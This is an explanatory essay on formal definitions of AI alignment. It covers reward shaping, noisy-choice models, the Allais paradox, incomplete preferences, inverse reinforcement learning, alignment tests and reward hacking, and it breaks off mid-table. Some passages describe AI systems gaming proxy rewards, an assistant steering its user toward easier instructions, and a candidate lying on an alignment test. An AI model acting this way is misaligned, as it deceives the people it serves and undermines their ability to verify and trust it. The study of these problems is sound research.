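The derivation of shaping assumed a process that never ends. If the process stops after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish, and the agent can influence which state it ends in. Suppose every potential in the two-route example is 0, except for a potential of 10 on arriving late by the coastal route. The last coastal leg then gives a reward of 0 + 10 − 0 = 10. The coastal return rises to 11 while the inland return stays at 10, so the assistant now prefers to make Maya late.

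The usual remedy, which Jenner and Gleave state for processes of finite length, is to require a potential of zero in every end state. Suppose instead that the final state has a potential of 10, and that the process continues with γ = 0.9 while the assistant waits there. Shaping then adds 9 − 10 = −1 to the reward at each further step. Discounted back to the moment of arrival, these losses add up to 10 and would exactly cancel the surplus, which remains if the process ends on arrival because the losses never occur.

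The rule also limits when a designer can safely add a constant to every reward. Adding a constant to a utility function is always harmless. Adding 2 to every reward is harmless in an endless process with discounting, but it can change the best choice in a process that ends, because it corresponds to a potential that isn't zero at the end. Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 10 for booking a direct train, which has one leg, and a total of 9 for a slower journey with three legs. With 2 more for each leg and no discounting, the direct train comes to 12 and the slower journey to 15, so the assistant would choose the slower journey because of its extra legs.

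### Agents that randomise

An agent that always takes the best action behaves the same if all its rewards double. Many models of behaviour instead assume an agent that takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. Researchers who infer a person's rewards from her behaviour often use such a model to allow for her mistakes. In one common model, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where the value is the expected return from taking the action and then acting optimally. The number β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions.

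If β is 0.2, the odds in favour of the early train (worth 95) over the late train (worth 90) are exp(0.2 × 5), or about 2.7 to 1, so the agent books the early train 73% of the time. If all the rewards double, the gap between the trains grows from 5 to 10, the odds rise to about 7.4 to 1, and the agent books the early train 88% of the time. Shaping doesn't change the odds, because it takes the same amount off the value of both trains.

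Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe another popular model, in which the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for randomising between actions. If the rewards double and the bonus stays the same, the bonus counts for half as much relative to the rewards, so the agent randomises less. Skalse and colleagues prove that for both kinds of agent, two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when they differ only by shaping and redistribution. Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant therefore can change these agents' policies, even though it preserves the policy ordering.

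An assistant whose rewards exactly match Maya's could therefore still book the wrong train 27% of the time, while a copy with doubled rewards would do so only 12% of the time. The strict definition counts both as aligned because they rank all policies the same way. To make them behave the same way too, a developer would have to halve β when doubling the rewards.

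## Does a person have a utility function to match?

The strict definition applies only if Maya has a utility function, and she has one if her preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Experiments suggest that many people violate the independence axiom, and some philosophers argue that a sensible person can violate the completeness axiom.

### The Allais questions

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that many people answer in ways that violate independence. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky gave a version of these choices to 72 students and university staff. The sums were imaginary and in Israeli pounds, when a typical Israeli family had about 3,000 pounds a month to live on.

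| Question | Option | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| 1 | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| 2 | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 17% |
| 2 | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 83% |

Suppose Maya answers as the majority did. In question 1, both options include a 66% chance of 2,400, so they differ only in what happens the other 34% of the time. Question 2 contains exactly the same difference, but the shared 66% now brings nothing. Independence says that the shared part should not matter, so Maya should take the safer option both times or the riskier one both times. If nothing is worth 0 to her, her first answer requires

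0.34·u(2,400) > 0.33·u(2,500)

and her second requires the opposite. No utility function can satisfy both, so an assistant that has one, whatever its numbers, will fail to share at least one of her two preferences.

Kahneman and Tversky found that 61% of their participants gave both majority answers. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated 17 of the 20 questions in the 1979 study with 4,098 people in 19 countries, with amounts in current local money. Twelve of the 13 contrasts between questions that the original argument rested on came out the same way, but 77% of the effects measured country by country were smaller than in 1979.

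Those totals cover the whole study. For the Allais questions alone, *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior* reports the answers of 1,199 Japanese respondents. The most common combination, at 49%, violated the axiom by pairing the certain option on the first question with the gamble on the second. Another 6% violated it in the opposite direction, while 26% chose the gamble both times and 18% chose the safer option both times, as the axiom allows. The first violation was about eight times as common as the second, but the two would be about equally common if people broke the axiom only through slips that were equally likely on both questions.

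The pattern depends on the experiment's design. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, examined 81 experiments and called the finding fragile. It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when experimenters list the probabilities instead of describing a lottery in stages. The 1979 questions have all of these features. Some other designs reverse the pattern. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, report that a related violation depends on design in a similar way. In that violation, people switch from the safer to the riskier option when both chances of winning shrink in the same proportion.

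Given this fragility, expected utility may still predict choices well in many ordinary settings. The fragility helps the strict definition less, because the theorem counts a lottery as the same whether it is described in stages or as a list of probabilities. If Maya's answer changes with the description, she has no single ranking of lotteries for the assistant to share.

A defender can also say that the experimenters left a relevant detail out of the outcomes. Getting nothing is worse if Maya has just turned down a certain 2,400. Suppose 2,500 is worth 100 to her, 2,400 is worth 96, and nothing is worth 0, or −100 if she turned down the certain 2,400. The certain option then has the higher expected utility in question 1 (96 against 95.36), and the gamble has the higher expected utility in question 2 (33 against 32.64). On this account her answers are consistent, and the assistant should take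 her regret into account. But if the defender may add a new feature to the outcomes whenever her choices look inconsistent, no choice could count against the axiom.

### Options on a par

Suppose Maya has two job offers, one near her parents and one abroad, where the work is more interesting. After weeks of thought, she prefers neither. She would rather have the home job with an extra $500 a year than without it, so if she were indifferent between the two original offers, she would prefer the improved home job to the job abroad. But she is just as undecided with the extra $500, so she was not indifferent.

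Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. If it is right, no utility function can represent Maya's attitude to the offers. Giving one job a higher number would imply a preference she doesn't have, and giving them equal numbers would imply that adding $500 to one offer would make her prefer it, which it doesn't.

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options can be on a par, a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal. The small-improvement argument alone leaves open the possibility that the options cannot be compared at all. Chang responds by comparing Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and a slightly more creative Mozart would not clearly beat Michelangelo, so they are not equals either. She then imagines a sculptor so bad that Mozart plainly surpasses him, who improves a little at a time until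 he is as good as Michelangelo. Mozart is comparable with the sculptor at the start, and Chang holds that a small improvement in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must still be comparable with the sculptor once he matches Michelangelo.

Critics question that step because it resembles the argument that a heap stays a heap each time one grain is removed, so a single grain is a heap. Others think there is no fourth relation. It may be vague which job is better, or one may be better without Maya knowing it. In the latter case, she could still lack a preference until she found out.

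Chang's parity is a relation between the values of two options, while completeness concerns what Maya prefers. She could judge the jobs to be on a par and then develop a preference by committing herself to one of them. But until she does, completeness fails, and whether the jobs are on a par or incomparable makes no difference to the strict definition. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, cites empirical studies as showing that people have such gaps in their preferences. Its example is the choice between staying in a democracy and facing a serious risk of poverty, or moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

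### What preferences leave out

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use such gaps to argue more broadly against what they call the preferentist approach to alignment, which they summarise in four theses. One is about groups. The other three are that people approximately maximise a utility or reward function, that rational agents, including AI systems, maximise expected utility, and that an AI aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. The strict definition closely resembles the last of these three.

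They say the approach fails as a description of people in several ways. People depart from the best choice systematically, so it isn't enough to model them as maximisers who make occasional random mistakes. A reward function defined step by step can't easily express preferences that extend over time, such as wanting to keep a promise, unless each state already records the relevant history. A utility function can express those preferences, but it can't represent two options that a person can't compare.

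Their deepest objection would hold even if Maya obeyed every axiom. A preference ranks two options but doesn't include her reasons for ranking them that way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard her preferences as products of her values and reasons, and they propose modelling a decision in three stages. Maya would first judge each job by separate standards, such as how close it is to her family and how interesting the work is. She would then weigh these standards against each other, as far as she can. Finally, she would choose using the resulting ranking, which might have gaps. An assistant that knew only the final ranking could not tell how she would judge an unfamiliar job.

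Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that, as a standard for AI, expected utility theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. It specifies how an agent should pursue its preferences but gives little guidance on which preferences are acceptable. It also rules out little behaviour, since even a system that does nothing maximises some utility function. They also see an advantage in AI systems with deliberate gaps in their preferences. An assistant that earns a reward for carrying out each instruction and tries to maximise the total has a reason to talk Maya into giving it easier instructions. Building on work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, they suggest an assistant that ranks courses of events against each other only when they contain the same instructions at the same times. It would carry out each instruction as well as it could but have no preference about which ones it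 received. They concede that nobody yet knows how to build such gaps into systems at scale.

They accept reward functions in some narrow settings, where people are often willing to trade their values off against each other. Travel planning is one of their examples, so an assistant that only books Maya's trains could reasonably work from a single scale. For a general assistant, they propose aiming instead at the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would help Maya make an informed choice between the two job offers and stay neutral about which is best.

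### Can inconsistent agents be exploited?

The main reply to all this comes from coherence arguments, which try to show that a clever trader could, at no risk, take money from an agent that breaks the axioms.

Suppose Maya holds a ticket with a 34% chance of winning 2,400. Her second answer to the Allais questions suggests that she would pay a small fee to replace the prize with a gamble that has a 33 in 34 chance of paying 2,500, because her overall chance of 2,500 would then be 33%. If the ticket wins, the trader offers her a certain 2,400 in place of the gamble. She prefers certainty, as she did in question 1, so she pays a second fee to get the original prize back. If the ticket loses, she has paid the first fee for nothing. Maya can avoid buying back the original prize if she foresees the second trade and refuses the first, or if she keeps the gamble as planned once the ticket has won.

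A gap in her preferences seems to expose her to a similar loss. Suppose she has the home job with the extra $500. She is offered the job abroad instead, and since she prefers neither, she may accept. She is then offered the home job without the $500, and she may accept that for the same reason. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with a job she considers worse than the one she started with.

Thornley replies, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report, that Maya needs only one extra rule: never accept an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the home job with the $500, she will refuse the same job without it, so the trader's scheme fails. The philosopher Sami Petersen has formalized a rule of this kind that protects agents with incomplete preferences from such schemes. The drawback is that Maya must remember what she has turned down, and after the first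 trade she acts as if she preferred the job abroad to the plain home job. But she never has to decide in advance how the two jobs compare.

The reply also threatens the arguments for the other axioms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who gives the fullest version of the coherence arguments, first defends completeness and then relies on it to defend transitivity, continuity and independence. If his defence of completeness fails, his arguments for the other three lose a premise. Thornley asks whether advanced AI systems will obey the axioms and takes no position on whether rationality requires them to.

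The philosopher Adam Bales argues that behaving like an expected-utility maximiser can have substantial drawbacks for an agent and bring only limited benefits. One drawback is the computation required. According to work by Modibo Camara that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, for a large class of utility functions, no feasible procedure can make choices that both comply with the axioms and maximise the function exactly.

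Even a successful coherence argument would show only that Maya ought to have a utility function, not that she has one or which one it should be, so the strict definition would still have a problem. She can make her Allais answers consistent by changing either one, and either change would protect her from the trader.

### The preferences she would have on reflection

Perhaps the assistant should match the preferences Maya would have if she thought things through. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, first answered a version of the Allais questions the way most people do, then noticed that his answers broke his own axioms and changed one of the answers. He thought he had corrected a mistake, but Allais thought the usual answers could be reasonable.

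The researcher Stuart Armstrong has a programme for building a utility function out of preferences that he accepts are contradictory and underdefined. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he discusses how to identify a person's partial preferences, combine them into a utility function and idealise the result. Under the strict definition, the assistant could then be compared with that function. But the method has to settle conflicts that Maya has not settled. If two reasonable methods resolve her Allais answers or her choice of job differently, they produce different functions, and her present preferences don't favour either. The assistant would then match a version of Maya's preferences that depends on which method was used.

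A less demanding defence treats the utility function as just a model. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, grants that an immensely complicated utility function could in principle model a person's preferences. It adds that there are endless other ways to model them, and that we should choose between models by how useful they are. One reply to the post shows how to fit a utility function to almost any agent, by assigning, at each moment, a utility of 1 to the action the agent will actually take and 0 to every other action.

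The recipe fits Maya's Allais answers only because it scores each action separately, and so would fit any answers she gave. The theorem was informative because a utility function over outcomes links her choices in different situations, so that some answers to question 1 rule out some answers to question 2. An assistant given the recipe's scores as its objective would learn what Maya does, including her mistakes, but not which job she would want if a third offer arrived.

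If a utility function is only a model, several models may describe Maya's choices about equally well and still disagree about cases she has never faced. The same assistant could then count as aligned under one model and misaligned under another. It would also be hard to tell from her behaviour which model to use. Defining Maya's utility function as the one an aligned assistant would have would be circular, so it could not test whether any assistant is aligned.

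### A set of functions instead of one

If Maya breaks only completeness, there is a more exact repair. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed that, under suitable conditions, dropping completeness still leaves a utility function that respects every preference she has. It says more than she does, however, because it also ranks the options between which she has a gap. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that a set of utility functions can represent her preferences without adding any. Maya likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. Where the functions disagree, she has a gap. (Both results still assume independence, so they don't help with the Allais answers.)

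Two functions are enough for the job offers. The first puts more weight on family and the second on work.

| | No job | Home | Home + $500 | Abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family function | 0 | 8 | 8.1 | 5 |
| Work function | 0 | 5 | 5.1 | 8 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

Both functions rank the home job with the $500 above the home job without it, so Maya does too. They differ on whether the home job ranks above the job abroad, with or without the money, which is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. Adding the average to the set doesn't change Maya's rankings, because whenever the first two functions rank two options the same way, the average does too.

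"The same utility function" can now be read in two ways. On the stricter reading, the assistant's set must yield the same preferences and gaps as Maya's. On the looser reading, the assistant's utility function can be any one in her set. If her preferences were complete, the two readings would coincide, because all the functions in her set (apart from any that rated everything equally) would be positive affine transformations of each other.

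Suppose the assistant has to answer both employers. With Maya's whole set, it has no preference between the job at home and the job abroad. With only the family function it accepts the job at home, and with only the work function it accepts the job abroad. Both of these single-function assistants match Maya on the looser reading even though they don't match each other, which could not happen under the original definition. An assistant with the average function treats the two jobs as equal, so an extra $500 from either employer would be enough for it to decide which country Maya lives in.

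The looser reading also permits some large risks. Suppose the job abroad is certain, while holding out for the home job carries a 30% chance of no job. On the family function, holding out has an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, against 5 for the job abroad, so an assistant with that function holds out. On the work function, the figures are 3.5 and 8. Because the two functions rank the options differently, Maya herself has no preference. If the chance of getting the home job fell to 60%, the job abroad would score higher on both functions, and the assistant would take it.

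A utility function in the set therefore never reverses one of Maya's preferences, though one at the edge of the set can rate two options equally when she prefers one. At a 62.5% chance of the home job, the family function rates the two options equally, but Maya prefers the job abroad because her other function rates it higher. A weighted average that gives both functions some weight shares all of Maya's strict preferences, as the repaired version of Worley's one-way condition requires. When Maya's preferences have gaps, that condition is weaker than the strict definition, and the agent may rank the jobs where she does not.

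Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to this freedom. An assistant that fills Maya's gaps may steer her towards one career before she has formed a preference about it, so they want AI systems to preserve the gaps. An assistant that shares her whole set has no preference of its own for one career, but that doesn't determine what it does when it must choose. It could ask her. It could also accept the home job every time out of habit, and then it would act just like the assistant with the family function, even though its preferences matched hers exactly.

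## Can a person's utility function be found and a match confirmed?

Suppose Maya does have a utility function. An assistant must learn what it is before it can share it, and her behaviour is the most plentiful evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. This is difficult because her behaviour depends on both what she wants and how she turns wants into actions, and nobody can see either.

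Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second of these a planner. A planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. They assume that the observer already knows Maya's policy perfectly and can predict what she will do in every state. Even then, every possible reward function fits, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into exactly that policy. (The proof, which they call trivial, uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the same policy.)

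Suppose Maya always books the early train to the wedding. Here are three ways to read this, using her earlier numbers for the first.

| Reading | Early train | Late train | Missing the ceremony | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 95 | 90 | 0 | Takes the highest |
| Anti-rational | −95 | −90 | 0 | Takes the lowest |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always books early |

The readings predict the same bookings but would lead an assistant to act very differently. If it accepts the first, it will book the early train. If it accepts the second, it will try to make Maya miss the ceremony, since 0 is the best result on that row. If it accepts the third, it has no reason to do anything for her.

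Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves her behaviour the same in every environment. Each new environment could rule out some reward functions if the observer knew that she always chose the best option. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is one more action that fits all three readings. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments of their own values vary with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

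They also borrow a theorem on how much the assistant could lose because of this ignorance. Whatever policy it follows, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half the largest amount that any policy could lose under any reward function.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The obvious reply is that an anti-rational Maya is far-fetched and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function.

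The simplest reading that fits Maya's behaviour consists of a planner and a reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives her policy, which adds very little to the program. Another short step turns the policy into the habit reading, in which the reward is zero and the planner always returns this policy. So the habit reading is at most slightly more complex than the simplest one. The same argument applies to the recipe from the LessWrong discussion, which rewards her for whatever she does. The anti-rational reading needs only two more minus signs than the rational one, so the two are about equally complex.

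Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible reading had the shortest program. The argument therefore requires a language that, like ordinary ones, can express operations such as negation and finding a maximum in a few words.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible reading is more complex than the habit reading. A sensible reading would have to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they do over the Allais questions. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity still can't distinguish Maya's reward function from its exact opposite.

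People infer each other's preferences every day, and they often agree on what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a machine given a few such assumptions could infer the rest from data. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out finding Maya's utility function, but the observer has to start with some assumption about how she chooses.

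### What mistakes reveal

Skalse and colleagues work out how much an observer can learn if that assumption is correct. Suppose Maya is Boltzmann-rational, so she sometimes takes the worse option. Her utilities are still 0 for no hotel room, 6 for a plain room and 10 for a sea view, and β is 0.2. She chooses the plain room over no room 77% of the time, and the sea view over the plain room 69% of the time.

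An observer can work backwards from these percentages to Maya's relative utilities. Under this model, the logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in utility. It is 1.2 for the first choice and 0.8 for the second, so the plain room is 1.2/(1.2 + 0.8) = 60% of the way up Maya's scale. The observer doesn't need to offer her any gambles or know β, which cancels out of the ratio.

We can also infer a person's reward function from sequences of her choices. With enough data and the right model of the noise in those choices, only shaping and redistribution remain undetermined, so an assistant with the inferred reward function would match her exactly in the environment where she made them.

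If Maya never made a mistake, the observer would learn less. She would always choose the plain room over none and the sea view over the plain room, and utilities of 0, 3 and 10 would explain this just as well. The observer would also learn little about whatever she avoids. If she always travels inland, the rewards along the coast could be almost anything, as long as they didn't make the coast worth a detour. This matters mainly if the assistant has to do more than find the best route on the same map.

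However, mistakes are informative only if they follow the assumed pattern. Under a Boltzmann model, equally frequent mistakes imply equal stakes, so the model would give the wrong result for Whitfill and Slocum's example of the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No simple model of human choice is exactly right. Skalse and Abate asked which errors in the model an observer can tolerate. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, a wrong β is the only error that is sure to leave the policy ordering intact. The observer can still recover Maya's optimal policies under a wider range of errors, as long as she might take any action and takes the best ones most often. An observer who assumes that Maya always chooses optimally can't tolerate any error.

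Those results require perfect recovery. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that small errors can't be relied on to do only small harm. The paper measures the distance between reward functions on a scale where 1 means that they rank policies in opposite orders. Even a tiny error in the observed policy can put the inferred reward function at a distance of almost 1 from the true one. This holds for every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including Boltzmann rationality.

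When Maya barely cares which train she takes, a small error in the recorded frequency can reverse the preference an observer infers. If the early train is worth 0.02 more to her than the late one, then with β at 0.2 she books it 50.1% of the time. An observer who records 49.9% will conclude that she prefers the late train. That mistake does her almost no harm, but errors about choices she almost never makes can be serious. If she makes some terrible choice once in 10,000 times, the difference in utility under the model is 46. If she makes it once in a million times, the difference is 69. An observer with a record of a few thousand choices can't distinguish these cases, and so may badly underestimate how much she wants to avoid the worst outcomes.

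If the observer has the discount factor or the transition probabilities even slightly wrong, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one. That is about the distance between two reward functions picked at random. Yet studies of how steeply people discount the future give a wide range of estimates.

These are all worst-case results, in which a single pair of awkward reward functions can break the guarantee. An observer who could rule out implausible reward functions in advance might do better. Skalse and Abate cite an experimental study by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards and that more accurate models reduce them. So it is worth improving the model of behaviour, even though nobody can say how accurate it has to be.

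Maya's behaviour may not show that the model is wrong. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward function. If she has a systematic bias, the model can fit her choices in one environment perfectly by treating the bias as something she wants.

### An exam for assistants

Maya may know what she wants and only need to check whether a particular assistant has the same goals. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this check to a driving test, a short set of questions that works for any candidate. It calls a robot exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function from every starting state. This requirement is weaker than the strict definition's.

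Their exact test assumes that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features. Say the features are being at the ceremony and waiting in the cold. With weights of 100 and −5, Maya gets her usual 95 for the early train and 90 for the late one. An assistant with weights w₁ and w₂ prefers the early train if w₁ + w₂ is more than 0.9w₁, or in other words if

0.1·w₁ + w₂ > 0

Maya's weights give 5, but an assistant with weights of 100 and −12 gets −2. It would spare her the cold even though that makes her too likely to miss the wedding, so it fails.

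The full test contains one such inequality for each pairing of a best action with a worse one in each state, with redundant inequalities removed. If there are finitely many states and actions, the list is finite, and any assistant that satisfies every inequality is aligned in that environment. The tester can ask the assistant for its weights, ask for its rewards in a few states (at most as many as there are features) and calculate the weights from them, or ask which of two courses of events it prefers. In one small grid world, two comparisons were enough, one checking that the robot would rather reach its goal than keep wandering and the other that it would rather walk on land than enter the water.

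The proof depends on the assumption of shared features. If the assistant also values a commission on late-train tickets, it could satisfy the inequality and still book the late train. The assistant must also be rational, meaning that it always takes the best action by its own reward function. This lets the tester infer from a few answers what the assistant will do elsewhere.

If Maya can only watch what the assistant does, an exact test is impossible. An assistant that books the early train today may be indifferent between the trains and book the late one tomorrow. A test that relies on the assistant's answers also assumes they are true. An assistant that knew Maya's preferences and wanted the job could give the answers she hoped for.

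Brown and colleagues prove that two queries can verify a robot's alignment across infinitely many environments that have the same states and the same human reward function. But the tester must be able to build any test environment, and each query must reveal everything the robot would do in it.

Most people can't write down their reward function, so Brown and colleagues also tried building tests from a person's preferences between simulated car journeys. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every candidate correctly, and one of them needed only six questions. In a first pilot with real people's preferences, the accuracy was 72%, which is too low to confirm a match with much confidence.

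### Measuring the preferences of language models

The exam assumes that the candidate has a reward function. A language model learns to produce text, and it isn't obvious that it has stable preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, set out to measure them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two states they would prefer, requiring them to reply with "A" or "B".

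To turn the answers into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve. Each outcome x has a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (here it has nothing to do with potentials). If the means differ by exactly the square root in the denominator, the model chooses x 84% of the time. This is much the same inference as the one from Maya's hotel choices, so it also depends on an assumption about the noise.

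Larger models gave more coherent answers. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The utilities fitted to larger models were also better at predicting choices that had been left out of the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues then added lotteries to the comparisons to check the assumption about noise. If the fitted utilities measure more than the order of a model's preferences, the utility of a lottery should equal the average utility of its outcomes. The gap between the two shrank as the models grew. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activations. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the models pursue it as a goal.

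But coherent averages don't establish that a preference is stable. Each question appeared with the options in both orders and the results were pooled, so a model that always replied "A" would look perfectly indifferent. Larger models were more consistent between versions of the same question, but a model that has to pick a letter can't say that it has no preference. A stricter test would allow "no preference" as an answer, reword the outcomes and put the same choice in the middle of a longer task. If the answers changed, there would be several candidate utility functions and no obvious way to choose which one Maya should compare with hers.

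The best-known numbers in the study need particular care. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about 10 American lives for one Japanese life. They got this by fitting a curve to the utility of N lives in each country:

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

If both countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their b values. A difference of 2.3a gives the reported rate of 10, but 1.6a would give 5 and 3a would give 20, so modest errors in the utilities become large errors in the exchange rate. Mazeika and colleagues also say the same model may deny any such preference if asked outright. They take the pattern across many choices to be its real preference and the denial to be superficial. They may be right, but they are making an assumption about how the model's answers relate to its values, and Armstrong and Mindermann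 showed that an observer can't avoid assumptions of this kind.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to move a model's utilities towards a chosen target, the preferences of a synthetic citizens' assembly. This is close to what the strict definition requires of a developer. They drew profiles of citizens from US census data, collected preferences for each profile and retrained the model to share the assembly's preferences. They report that this reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios, but they call the method preliminary.

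Even a model with a perfect score on such a questionnaire might not act on the preferences it states. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility only a little over 60% of the time.

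## How much harm can a near match do?

If nobody can confirm an exact match, Maya will probably get an assistant whose objective is only close to hers. Such an objective is a proxy, which the agent pursues in place of the principal's true one. Proxies can go badly wrong, as in the well-known case of an AI that played a boat-racing game by spinning in circles to collect bonus items and never followed the track. That proxy was crude, but several theorems show that a more accurate one isn't guaranteed to do proportionately less harm.

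### Rewards that disagree about some policy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Write J_P for a policy's expected return under the principal's rewards and J_A for its expected return under the agent's. The functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

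J_P(π) < J_P(π′) and J_A(π) > J_A(π′)

An agent that switched from policy π′ to policy π would raise its own return and lower the principal's. If no pair of policies allows this, the two functions are unhackable, although one may still give two policies equal returns when the other does not.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its total reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

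| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | The missing kitchen is worth no more than one other room |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The proxy ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone |

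These results assume that the robot can't randomise. If it can, even the first proxy is hackable. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Tossing a coin, then cleaning only the attic if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, has an expected reward of 0.5 under both functions. Cleaning the kitchen is therefore better than the coin toss under the true function but worse under the proxy.

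Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If the agent can follow any randomised policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The hotel example illustrates the main idea. Maya and the assistant agreed on the best and worst outcomes but placed the plain room at different points in between, so they disagreed about some gambles.

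In general, two unhackable reward functions that each prefer some policies to others share a best policy and a worst one. Every other policy lies somewhere between these two on each function's scale. If a policy's positions on the two scales differed, some mixture of the best and worst policies would fall between those positions, and the functions would rank the mixture and the policy in opposite orders. Unhackability rules this out, so every policy has the same position on both scales and the match is exact.

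This argument needs an agent that can pick one of two policies at random and then stick to it. A policy that looks only at the present state usually can't do that. In a corridor, choosing left or right at random at every step is different from choosing a direction once and keeping to it. For policies without memory, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a)·F(s, a)

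Here F(s, a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. Small changes to a policy can shift these counts in any direction that the environment allows. Two functions that don't match exactly will rank some of these shifts differently. This is true even among policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, because there is still room for small changes.

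An exception arises if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, such as all those that never randomise. Skalse and colleagues claimed that for any reward function, there is then another that is unhackable with it, doesn't match it exactly and still ranks some policies above others. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from their theorem, which is that the visit counts of the policies must not all lie on one straight line. For example, if there are only two policies and the first function ranks one higher, any other function must match that ranking, reverse it or rank all policies equally. When the counts don't lie on a line, one can gradually change the rewards towards their opposites and stop at the first tie. The resulting function ties some policies that the original ranked differently, but doesn't reverse any of the original rankings.

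The cleaning robot shows that the exception doesn't make such proxies easy to find. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward function for a narrow task, used as a proxy for a person's broader values, will always be hackable if the agent can randomise freely. But hackability is binary, so a pair of functions counts as hackable whether the worst disagreement leaves the principal with a dusty shelf or destroys her house.

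### Proxies that leave something out

To find out how large the loss can be, we need a model of what the agent gives up. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world as a list of attributes, such as health or beauty. The principal wants more of every attribute, but the agent's proxy counts only some of them. A constraint function C rises with every attribute, and only states with C at or below zero are feasible, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

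In their example, the designers of a content feed care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each gets a score, and utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers give the system a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement. The scores below are illustrative, assuming that none can fall below zero.

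| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
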